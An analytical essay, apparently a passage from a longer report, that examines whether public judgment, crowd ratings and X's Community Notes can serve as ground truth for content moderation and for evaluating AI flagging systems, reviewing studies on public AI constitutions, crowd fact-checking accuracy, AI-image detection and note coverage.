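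The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better, since the study had no independent answer to compare them with. The moderators, not the public, decided whose views should count, and a different moderator could have chosen a different jury. Simulations can estimate which groups a jury would protect, but someone has to decide which groups should be protected. The jurors are also only predictions, so they can't hear an argument and change their minds, or object that the question is badly put, as real jurors can.

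A claim about a named group is easier to check than a claim about "the public". If a developer reports that a system matches the predicted majority of a specified jury, readers know what the score measures and can object if they think the jury is the wrong one.

### Asking the public to write the rules

AI companies have experimented with asking the public for general rules instead of verdicts on single cases. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 Americans how an AI chatbot should behave. Huang and colleagues describe how participants used a version of Polis, the online consultation tool, to propose principles and vote on one another's. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable suggestions, which left 275 statements, and ranked them with this formula:

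score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Groups A and B are the two clusters of opinion that Polis found. Multiplying their shares of support penalizes a statement that either group dislikes. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.48, while one with 86% in both scores 0.74. The effective cutoff was 0.723, so only the second would pass.

The surviving statements became a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas also appeared in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each document. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of an established test. Landemore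 takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better. The result is encouraging, but it is an odd argument for the view that the public sets the standard, because the participants didn't set the standard used in the bias test.

The researchers also made many choices that affected the result. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, supplied 21 opening statements as examples, and set the cutoff so that the public document would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. They didn't ask what a model should do when principles conflict, as two of their own opening statements can. Under one, the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, and under the other, it should protect free speech even when content might be harmful or offensive. A moderator ruling on a crude joke about immigrants needs to know which principle comes first.

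Agreement on principles can also hide disagreement about cases. Participants in the Anthropic project mostly agreed with one another, but nearly everyone can support an instruction to be unbiased. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) instead asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to specific prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which are also among the most contested subjects in content moderation.

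OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, it adopted some and rejected or postponed others, without checking the final wording with participants. It also warns that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec and could have raised the 80% figure.

Later efforts have mostly kept that division of labor. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in public feedback. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run a public forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, which it describes in *People Shaping AI*. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a process for citizens to keep revising the constitution of a national AI model, but does not report one in use. Anthropic replaced its constitution in January 2026, and *Claude's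 new constitution* (2026) calls the new document a crucial part of training. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with advice from outside experts and the model, but not from the public. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) likewise finds that company employees write most of these documents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that companies have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them, and that they have little incentive to give up control.

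Most of these projects concern what a chatbot should say, not which posts a platform should remove. Meta came closer to moderation in 2022, when nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying on its virtual reality platform. Landemore, who advised an earlier OpenAI program on public input, wants companies to consult hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots, followed by citizens' assemblies. She acknowledges that the chatbots would not be neutral. The Economist found that AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in international surveys, so a model's summary of the public's views could reflect the model's values instead.

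### When the public is wrong

The obvious objection is that majorities can wrong minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises this objection to the Anthropic project, which it calls a kind of majority rule. The criticism is only partly fair, because the scoring formula was meant to prevent one large group from outvoting another. But the formula protects only the groups that the software detects from participants' votes, and the software found only two. Suppose 30 participants belonged to a religious minority, and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else accepted. Even if all 30 were in the smaller group, which had 386 members, 92% of that group would still support the statement, so it would score 0.92 and pass easily.

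Defenders can answer that a fair procedure would give such a minority more protection, for example by requiring its consent to rules that mainly affect it. Jury learning allows something similar by giving a targeted group more seats. But defenders then need a reason to protect that group and not another. Members of a hate group are also a minority, and rules against hate speech mainly affect them. The reason to deny them a veto has to be that their claim is weaker, and no one can establish that by counting votes.

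Democracies usually deal with the problem by preventing an ordinary majority from overriding certain rights. A platform could do the same by letting users decide how much swearing to allow but not whether to publish a stranger's address. Public judgment would then set the standard only within limits set by something else. Some defenders would say that the public sets those limits too, when it adopts a bill of rights in a calmer moment. That keeps the public in charge, but it also means that the public's judgment of a particular post can be wrong by its own standards.

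Landemore's defense of imperfect consultation has the same problem. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the documents. Calling this a correction implies that the exclusion was wrong even when the people consulted approved of it. A defender can reply that women were always part of the public but had not been consulted. That reply works for people who were left out, but not for a minority that took part, made its case and lost.

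Surveys of legitimacy can't fill the gap, because acceptance doesn't prove correctness. Pan and colleagues distinguish perceived legitimacy, whether people accept an authority, from normative legitimacy, whether the authority is justified. Their survey measured only perceived legitimacy, as did the one by Martel and colleagues. Even a justified authority can decide a case wrongly, as courts sometimes do. If 90% of users accepted a platform's removals, that would be good evidence that its process was stable, but the platform would still have to find out whether the other 10% were complaining because they had lost an argument or because the rules treated them unjustly.

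## How accurate crowds are when there is a right answer

People who trust the average and people who trust evidence disagree about how often a crowd gets facts right. Researchers can test this by showing the same claims to ordinary people and professional fact-checkers and comparing their verdicts. Two experiments published in 2021 did this with news articles. About a dozen people seemed to do as well as a fact-checker in one experiment, but no crowd did in the other.

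### Judging from the headline

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, started with 796 links from Facebook. Facebook's software had favored articles that concerned civic or health topics, looked likely to be false, or were spreading widely. The researchers dropped 299 articles because neither the headline nor the opening sentence made a factual claim, and another 34 because the links were dead. They then drew 207 articles at random from the rest.

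The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Each person judged 20 articles from the headline and lede, spending an average of 36 seconds on each, and half the participants also saw the publisher's web address. Three professional fact-checkers read all 207 articles in full and researched the main claims online. Both groups classified each article as true, misleading, false or "not sure", and rated it on seven scales, including how accurate, reliable and objective it was. The researchers averaged the seven ratings into one score. They then simulated crowds of different sizes by repeatedly drawing equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from the roughly 100 people who had rated each article.

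The fact-checkers' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The combined ratings of eight ordinary people who had seen the publisher's address correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score. For twelve people who had not seen the address, the correlation was 0.57. Neither figure differed significantly from 0.62. For 22 people who had seen the address, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher than 0.62. Ratings from ten people cost about 90 cents per article.

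This comparison favors the crowd. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with one other. An average is easier to match, because the quirks of the three people partly cancel out. Suppose the fact-checkers' scores are equally spread out and correlate at 0.62, and let c be the crowd's correlation with a single fact-checker:

correlation with the average of three = 3c / √(3 + 6 × 0.62) = 1.16c

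By this estimate, the 22-person crowd's correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average is equivalent to 0.57 with a single fact-checker, below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) also found that these crowds did worse than one fact-checker when compared on the same basis. The crowds still came fairly close, given that their members spent about half a minute on each headline.

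Allen and colleagues also tested how well the crowd's scores separated articles that the fact-checkers most often called true from the rest. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true article scores higher than a randomly chosen article that isn't true. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 26 raters, the AUC was 0.86 when they saw the publisher and 0.83 when they didn't. It was between 0.90 and 0.92 for the 102 articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the 105 on which they disagreed.

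AUC measures how well the crowd ranks articles, but a platform that wants to label them also has to choose a cutoff. Allen and colleagues found the best cutoff on four-fifths of the articles and tested it on the rest. The crowd's verdict matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict for 82.6% of articles when the set included only articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and for 74.2% when it included only articles on which they disagreed. Setting the cutoff this way requires fact-checkers' verdicts. Allen and colleagues would rather avoid a sharp cutoff and have platforms reduce an article's reach in proportion to its score.

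### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, gave their crowd a harder task. Every day for 39 days, they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear slant. About 90 American adults and a panel of professional fact-checkers read each article in full and judged it within 72 hours of publication. In total, the ordinary people gave 12,883 ratings of 135 articles.

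The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct. As a benchmark, they used how often one fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others, which was 72.8% of the time. Sanderson and Tucker report that crowds that simply voted were correct less than 63% of the time, whether the researchers drew their members at random or balanced them politically. Crowds of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%.

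The researchers also trained machine-learning models to predict the fact-checkers' verdict from the crowd's answers. Most of these methods did no better than a simple vote, but two reached 68%, close to the 69.4% benchmark for the articles in that test. One used answers from 25 ordinary people, and the other used answers from 10 people with high political knowledge.

The gap between the simple crowds and the professionals may be smaller than it looks. With 135 articles, a score of 63% has a margin of error of about eight points. Resnick and colleagues point out that one gap in the study, 62% for the crowd against 69% for a fact-checker, could be due to chance. But the benchmark may understate what professionals can do, because these fact-checkers only searched the internet, whereas a normal investigation can include calling the original sources.

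### Why the results differ

The choice of articles probably explains much of the difference. Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, rated the publishers of 46 of the Facebook articles as high or very high quality, 75 as mixed and 23 as low-quality or questionable. Another 12 articles came from satire sites. A reader who knows the publishers can sort many of these articles without knowing anything about the claims. Godel and colleagues used only low-quality sites, so readers could not use a site's reputation to tell its true stories from its false ones. Sanderson and Tucker also report preliminary evidence that people are significantly better at judging news from mainstream sources than news from low-quality ones.

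The age of the articles may matter too. Many of the Facebook articles were months or years old, so some raters could have heard how the story turned out. Readers in the other study saw articles before most fact-checking organizations had published anything about them. Platforms need verdicts that early, because most people who see a false story see it soon after publication.

Allen's crowd did better despite reading only headlines, which should have put it at a disadvantage. In *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) showed people recently published articles either in full or as a headline and lede. Reading the full text made people more likely to match the fact-checkers, by 8.9 percentage points when the publisher was hidden and 5.9 points when it was visible. Allen and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by excluding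 articles that made no factual claim in the headline or lede, which were more than a third of those Facebook supplied.

In both experiments, fewer raters were needed when they were politically knowledgeable. In the study by Allen and colleagues, using only the more knowledgeable half of the raters did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement. Godel and colleagues also needed fewer knowledgeable people than ordinary ones to reach 68%. A platform could save money by selecting its raters, but selection alone did not turn a poor crowd into a good one in either study.

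Both teams recommend using crowds alongside professionals rather than in place of them. A crowd's score might be good enough to decide which articles a fact-checker should see first, since a mistake would waste only some of the fact-checker's time, but it is a much weaker basis for removing a new story.

### When raters search for evidence

Few of Allen's raters could have looked anything up in half a minute. Resnick and colleagues tested whether searching improves a crowd's judgments on 374 articles, reusing articles from both experiments. They assigned liberal and conservative raters to three groups. The first only read the article. The second also searched for evidence and submitted a link to the best they found. The third didn't search but reviewed the links that the searchers had submitted.

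Searching for evidence and reviewing evidence both reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives. Searching brought the crowd's ratings closest to those of professional journalists. A panel of 16 or more people who had searched matched a journalist's ratings better than a panel of three other journalists did.

Aslett and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion about individual readers in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), which reports five experiments. In the first, they randomly encouraged some people to search online before judging new articles. Those people were 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true, a relative increase of 19%.

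In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false or misleading. The third experiment repeated the test with the same articles three to six months after publication, when more corrections should have been available. Searching still made people 6.6 points more likely to believe a false article. In a fourth experiment, on news about COVID-19, the increase was 6.7 points.

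In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. The harm was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. The researchers attribute this to data voids, topics on which a search engine has little reliable material. Unreliable sites often copy one another's stories and repeat distinctive phrases. Someone who searched for "measles shot killed 900 kids" might find five sites making the same claim and take them for independent confirmation, even if four had copied the fifth. Adding raters would not fix this if they all found the same five sites.

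The effect of searching online depends on what there is to find. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a study of 104 people, found that the average credibility rating for misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after participants searched the internet. The participants already doubted the videos, and plenty of reliable material about the pandemic was available. But the fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues, also about the pandemic, found the opposite, so searching may not help even when a subject is well covered.

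Searching can even improve a crowd's overall score while leading more people to believe false stories. In their real-time test, Aslett and colleagues found that searching made people 7.1 points more likely to call a true article true and 5.9 points more likely to call a false article true. The share who correctly identified false articles did not change significantly. This is possible because people could also answer that they couldn't tell, and searching seems to have moved some of them from that answer to "true". If half the articles were true, the share of correct verdicts would rise by between three and four points.

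That may partly explain why Resnick and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion, since they measured agreement with journalists across all the articles. Their searchers also had to choose a link to submit, which may have made them compare sources more carefully. A platform that asks raters to search should check the effect on true and false posts separately, because missed falsehoods matter most when it uses the crowd to find false posts.

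### Spotting AI-made images

When crowds are compared with fact-checkers, the fact-checkers may be wrong. The Reddit forum r/RealOrAI allows a different test, because some people who submit an image, video or other media know whether it is AI-made. They challenge other users to guess and send the answer privately to a bot. After 12 hours, the bot converts the comments into a score for how strongly the community believes the item is AI-made, and posts the answer.

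Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, analyzed 285 of these posts that had both an answer and a community score. Counting any score above one half as a verdict of "AI" gives these results:

| | Actually AI-made | Actually real |
|---|---|---|
| Community says AI | 95 | 55 |
| Community says real | 24 | 111 |

The community was right about 72.3% of the posts. Someone who called every post real would have been right about 58% of them, so the discussion contained useful information. But the users were too suspicious. They called a third of the real posts AI-made, and more than a third of their "AI" verdicts were wrong. A platform that labeled posts using these verdicts would have correctly labeled 95 fakes and mislabeled 55 real posts.

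Elmas also used language models to extract individual verdicts from comments that gave reasons, and 66% of the 594 verdicts were right. The precision and recall that Elmas reports imply that about half of these verdicts were on AI-made posts. The commenters therefore did considerably better than someone who always answered "real", who would have been right only about half the time. Elmas says they did worse, because he or she puts the score for always answering "real" at 69%. But only 130 of the 205 posts were real, which is 63%, and the share of real posts is the wrong baseline for verdicts because some posts had more comments than others.

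Combining a few of these verdicts did not reliably help. On the 20 posts with three verdicts, the majority was right only nine times. Nine of its eleven mistakes were real posts that it called AI-made. Two of three people can easily make the same mistake when they share a suspicion. Majorities of four or more were right 85% of the time, but on only 27 posts. Both samples are too small to show how accuracy changes with the number of judges.

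The community ranked posts better than its verdicts suggest. Its AUC was 0.80, not far below the figures for Allen's crowds, so real posts usually got lower scores than AI-made ones even when both were above one half. A higher cutoff would have avoided some of the false accusations but missed more AI-made posts. However, the right cutoff may change. Over the year of the study, the odds that the community would call a real post AI-made rose by about 16% a month. It also seemed to get better at catching AI-made posts, so its overall accuracy did not change significantly. A platform would need a steady supply of posts with known answers to keep adjusting the cutoff.

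One person who traces a picture to its source can provide better evidence than many who think the hands look wrong. Only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons mentioned tracing the item's origin, and those commenters concluded more often than not that the item was real. The share is low partly because the forum's rules forbid users to give away the answer to a challenge.

The forum's posts are not a fair sample of what people see online. Submitters may choose real pictures because they look fake, which would make the community seem more suspicious than it is of ordinary posts. Only 37% of the challenges had a recorded answer, and the submitters who supplied those answers could have been mistaken or dishonest. Users also read one another's comments before giving their own views. The study is still evidence that a crowd can do much better than chance but make many errors in one direction.

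### Measuring a crowd against experts who disagree

A later review by Martel and others, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, concludes that crowd ratings correlate strongly with fact-checkers' ratings across studies with different designs, articles and participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, the review found this for crowds as small as 20. Allen's result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke. But agreement with fact-checkers is a good measure of accuracy only to the extent that fact-checkers are right.

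Allen's three fact-checkers all gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.38, which researchers usually call "fair". The researchers had vetted the fact-checkers, given them 20 practice articles and discussed their disagreements, which turned out to be reasoned differences rather than misunderstandings.

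Other professionals have disagreed about as much. When four journalists checked the same articles, their ratings correlated at 0.67. Allen and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.66 between ratings by FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, and a separate comparison of well-known organizations in which agreement was as low as 0.47.

Published fact-checks can look more consistent than the judgments of Allen's fact-checkers. A 2023 analysis of 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact found that the two organizations generally agreed, according to *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, a beSpacific blog post about the review. The difference could come from who chooses the claims. Organizations can pick claims they expect to be able to settle, while Allen's fact-checkers had to judge whatever the researchers gave them. A platform's queue of suspicious posts is probably more like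 the second case.

Some of the disagreement may not be about facts, since two fact-checkers could agree on what happened and still differ over whether to call an article "misleading" or "false". The seven scales included whether the article was objective and whether its author wrote it without bias, so the combined score measured more than truth. Asking whether one specific claim is true would give a narrower measure, but it would miss articles that deceive readers with accurate statements.

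Disagreement among experts limits how well any crowd can score. If three fact-checkers' ratings correlate at 0.62 and their errors are unrelated, a perfect measure of what the ratings have in common would correlate with their average at about 0.91. Allen's crowd of 22 reached 0.66, so the experts' inconsistency can explain only part of its shortfall. The crowd compared especially well with the experts on political articles because the experts agreed less with one another there (0.56, compared with 0.69 for nonpolitical articles), which lowered the standard the crowd had to meet. The crowd's own agreement with the experts was no higher on political articles than on other subjects.

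Errors that experts share are harder to deal with, because they don't show up as disagreement. Suppose the experts' verdicts are right for 90% of a set of true-or-false claims and the crowd's are right for 80%. If the two groups make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on 74% of the claims. If the crowd also makes half of the experts' mistakes, they will agree on 80%. The crowd is equally accurate in both cases, but it scores higher when it shares more of the experts' errors.

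The same problem makes it hard to interpret political differences. In Allen's study, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans. Democrats may have judged the articles more accurately, or the fact-checkers may have shared some of Democrats' assumptions. The gap also appeared for nonpolitical articles, which is some evidence against a purely partisan explanation. In both parties, people who did well on tests of reflective thinking and political knowledge also agreed more with the fact-checkers, which suggests that the fact-checkers' verdicts reflect more than party loyalty. But we can't tell from these comparisons which group was right when they disagreed.

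### A test with answers from outside

The news experiments compared crowds with professionals but had no independent answers to check either group against. An experiment that added professionals to the Reddit study's design, which did have independent answers, could measure how often each group is right.

The researchers would collect new claims that later records or events are likely to settle. They could use death registers to check a claim about vaccine deaths, a certified count for one about an election result, and a court filing for one about whether prosecutors had charged somebody. Before collecting any judgments, they would write down which record would decide each claim and how they would treat partly true ones. They would choose claims at random from what people were sharing, not from the ones fact-checkers had picked.

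The crowd and the professionals would judge the claims at the same time, within a day or two of publication, without seeing each other's answers. The professionals would need enough time to call sources, which is one of their main advantages. The researchers could divide the crowd into people who search and people who don't, to test whether searching makes their answers more accurate or only closer to what journalists think. Whoever later compared the claims with the records would not know how either group had answered. The researchers would report false positives and false negatives separately.

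The test would have to be larger than the earlier ones. Suppose professionals judge 75% of claims correctly and the crowd judges 70% correctly, and exactly one of the two is right on 30% of claims. Researchers would need more than 900 settled claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a ten-point gap would take only a few hundred, but that is still more than the 135 articles that Godel and colleagues used.

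The researchers could never settle some claims, because nobody kept a record or because the post misled people without stating anything false. For these claims, they could report how often the crowd and the professionals disagreed, but not which group was right. If many of the most harmful posts involved unsettled claims, a good result on the settled ones would be weak evidence that a platform should trust either group with the rest.

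## Whether agreement across divides tracks truth or avoids controversy

In the news experiments, researchers could calculate a crowd score for every article, but Community Notes leaves most posts without a verdict because about nine in ten notes never pass X's bridging test. Anyone using Community Notes as ground truth therefore needs to know how often published notes are right and whether the lack of a published note is evidence that a post is fine.

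### How accurate published notes are

The clearest evidence on accuracy comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, led by researchers at the University of California San Diego. Reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, assessed a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. They found 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) puts the accurate share at 98%. Rounding probably explains the difference, since 200 accurate notes out of 205 would be 97.6%.

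The reviewers agreed about accuracy on 96% of the notes before they discussed their differences, and 93% of the notes cited sources of high or moderate credibility. A sample of this size is consistent with a true rate of about 94% to 99%. But notes about vaccines made up only 1.4% of those the team searched. Half of the sampled notes were about side effects, which reviewers can check against medical research. The result may not hold for notes about elections or wars.

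A stricter test of health notes gave a lower figure. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to assess 634 notes rated helpful. Of these, 11.7% failed on relevance and 14.0% on correctness. The researchers conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. However, the correctness test measured whether a note represented its sources faithfully, so the 14.0% is not a rate of false notes. A true note could fail by overstating its source's findings. On a wider range of subjects, *CommunityFact* (2026) reports that labels taken from published notes matched independent judgments of the claims 90.3% of the time.

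An accurate note can also appear under a true post. For *Fact-check? True!*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected posts that X users had asked Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to fact-check in January and February 2026, then looked up the posts' notes. Grok had rated 19,042 of the posts true or false, in nearly equal numbers. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok rated false and 1.6% of those it rated true, so about a fifth of the displayed notes were on posts Grok rated true. More than a third of those notes addressed framing, outdated information or side details and didn't dispute the post's main claim.

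In other cases Grok or the note may have been wrong. Wack and Warren cite an earlier comparison in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Grok's verdicts are good enough to show large patterns, but not to judge individual posts reliably. A published note is strong evidence that something about a post needs correcting, but weaker evidence that the post's main claim is false.

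### What a missing note means

The same data suggest that the lack of a displayed note is very weak evidence that a questioned post is true. Grok judged 48.6% of the 19,042 posts false, compared with 47.2% of those without a displayed note.

The figures also show where the missing notes went. For every 100 posts that Grok judged false:

- Contributors wrote no critical note on about 75.
- Contributors wrote at least one critical note on about 18, but X displayed none.
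- X displayed a note on 7.

Most false posts therefore lacked a note because nobody had written one, which was not a result of bridging. When contributors wrote critical notes, X displayed one on 27.5% of the posts that Grok judged false and 15.5% of those it judged true. Agreement across divides seems to track truth to some extent, though it leaves most false posts unmarked even when someone has written a critical note.

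Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied the system as a whole, using 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025, along with data on political divisions in 13 countries. X published 12.0% of the notes that called a post misleading and rejected 2.8%. The other 85.2% never received a verdict. Notes about elections did worse than other notes in all four elections that the researchers examined:

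| Election | Election notes published | All notes published in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X published 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. The rates are consistent with the researchers' argument about the system's design but don't prove it alone. Partisans may write worse notes during elections, and a good rule would then publish fewer of them. Telling these explanations apart requires checking the quality of the unpublished notes.

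### Fifty-one accurate notes, none published

One case from June 2026 comes close to such a check. Posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In fact, an automated results feed had updated his total about a minute after other candidates' totals, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. County records showed that Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. The Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles called the claim false.

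DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total, and 51 of the notes debunked the claim. X had published none of the 60 notes when DiResta downloaded the data on June 10. The notes had plenty of ratings, but the raters disagreed.

This is a single case, and DiResta chose it because the failure was striking. X can change a note's status for two weeks after someone writes it, so a few of the notes might have appeared later. But the case shows that partisan disagreement can keep an easily checked correction off a false post while the post is spreading, since poor notes, a shortage of raters or unclear evidence can't explain the failure.

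In two larger samples, most misleading election posts went uncorrected. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections and found that X was not displaying accurate notes on 209 of them, or 74% (Fortune, 2024). In October 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, sampled posts with false claims about the midterms and found that 93.1% carried no note. Only 13 did, which implies a sample of about 190 (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

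NewsGuard described the result as a percentage of false claims, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) shows that it was a percentage of posts, and many posts can repeat the same claim. The percentage also combines posts on which notes stalled with posts on which nobody wrote one. It is good evidence that notes cover few election falsehoods, but not that raters' disagreement is the reason.

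Coverage is lower still at Meta. In Mantzarlis's comparison, only 3% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025 had notes. The equivalent share on X was 20.5%. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did under its old US program, and that its system needs time to develop. That may be true, but a high total is little help to a developer if the notes are on other posts. Even on X, a developer who treated posts without notes as harmless would count about four in five of the posts AFP had debunked as harmless.

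### A disagreement that isn't left against right

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the single line in X's model is enough by fitting versions with one, two and three lines and using them to predict ratings left out of the fitting. The second line cut the prediction error by 6%, about a quarter of the improvement from the first. The third cut it by only 0.3%.

To test whether the second line merely separated one subject from another, the researchers estimated raters' positions without any notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on those two subjects. The second line improved the predictions more than the first did. People who disagree about one subject therefore tend to disagree in a similar way about others, even when the left-right divide doesn't explain the disagreement.

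Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine are furthest out on it. But they did not measure trust directly, and they say that part of the pattern may reflect region or language.

They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the fifth that divided raters least on the second line, compared with 11.7% in the fifth that divided them most.

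The note that corrects the measles post cites state death records. Democrats and Republicans who trust the health department might find the note helpful, while those in both parties who distrust the department might reject it. The records would be equally good evidence in either case. If X never published the note, that could be because raters distrusted the source, and the measles claim would still be false.

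Adding a second line to X's model would not by itself get these notes published under the current rule, because Andreou and Sirivianos found that their helpfulness scores were similarly low with one line or two. Some of the notes may deserve those scores. The second line would show that one group of raters finds them helpful, and X would have to decide how to use that information. It would publish fewer notes than now if it required agreement across both divides, and more if it accepted agreement across either one, including some that half the political spectrum rejects.

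### Notes that disappear

X keeps counting ratings after it publishes a note, and new ratings can reverse the decision. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. The odds of disappearing were about 17% higher for notes on health posts, 18% higher for notes on political posts, and lower for notes on science posts.

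Displaying a note immediately raised the number of ratings by 39%, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Raters whose past judgments resembled those of the note's author became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed with the author became more critical. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the critics' later ratings, the notes that had disappeared gained the most. They conclude that polarized rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does.

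That conclusion is plausible, but the rerun only weakly supports it. Removing critics' ratings will raise a note's score whether the critics are biased or have spotted a mistake. The researchers also found that critics marked down notes with high-quality sources, which is better evidence of bias, but they didn't check whether the notes that disappeared were accurate. X has since begun to delay some notes that it expects to lose their status, so the current rate may be lower.

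A post's label can depend on when a developer collects it. Wu and colleagues found that 17.6 hours typically passed before a health post's first note received a verdict. A post could therefore count as harmless in the morning, misleading by evening and harmless again a week later, even if neither the post nor the evidence changed.

### Why notes almost never confirm a post

Contributors can also write notes explaining that a post is not misleading. Wack and Warren found that these made up about a fifth of the 3.1 million notes in X's October 2026 data, but X's scoring code prevents them from being displayed, whatever ratings they receive. Only two had kept "helpful" status, both from the 2021 pilot, compared with 267,538 notes that flagged a post as misleading.

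Low ratings don't explain the gap. Contributors wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts that people had asked Grok about, and 60.6% of the ratings on those notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged a post. In the full data, the share of "helpful" ratings has been only a few percentage points lower for confirming notes than for flagging notes since 2023.

X stopped giving confirming notes a status for several months in 2022, after raters often objected that the posts didn't need a note. That is a reasonable objection to putting a notice under every accurate post. X says it plans to let confirming notes earn "helpful" status eventually. For now, published notes can show that an AI system was right to act on a post, but not that it was right to leave one alone.

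### What happens when "no note" is read as "fine"

Suppose 1,000 posts are misleading and 70 of them carry notes, which is about the rate in NewsGuard's sample. An AI system correctly flags 900 of the posts, including 63 with notes, and flags nothing else. A developer then grades the system, assuming that any post without a note is not misleading.

| | True result | Result measured from notes |
|---|---|---|
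| Correct flags | 900 of 900 | 63 of 900 |
| Precision | 100% | 7% |
| Recall | 90% (900 of 1,000) | 90% (63 of 70) |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.13 |

The developer would count 837 correct flags as false positives. Measured recall would be accurate only because the system caught the same share of posts with and without notes. A second system that flagged only the 70 posts with notes would score 100% on every measure. The developer would therefore choose the second system, which is worse because it misses 930 misleading posts.

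Leaving out posts without notes would avoid the false penalty, but every remaining post would be misleading, so a system that flagged everything would get a perfect score. To measure precision, the developer would need posts that someone had checked and found harmless, and Community Notes doesn't supply them. Recall would be easier to measure, but if most of the published notes were about scams, a system could catch 90% of the posts with notes while missing half of all election falsehoods.

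### Silence as the price of trust

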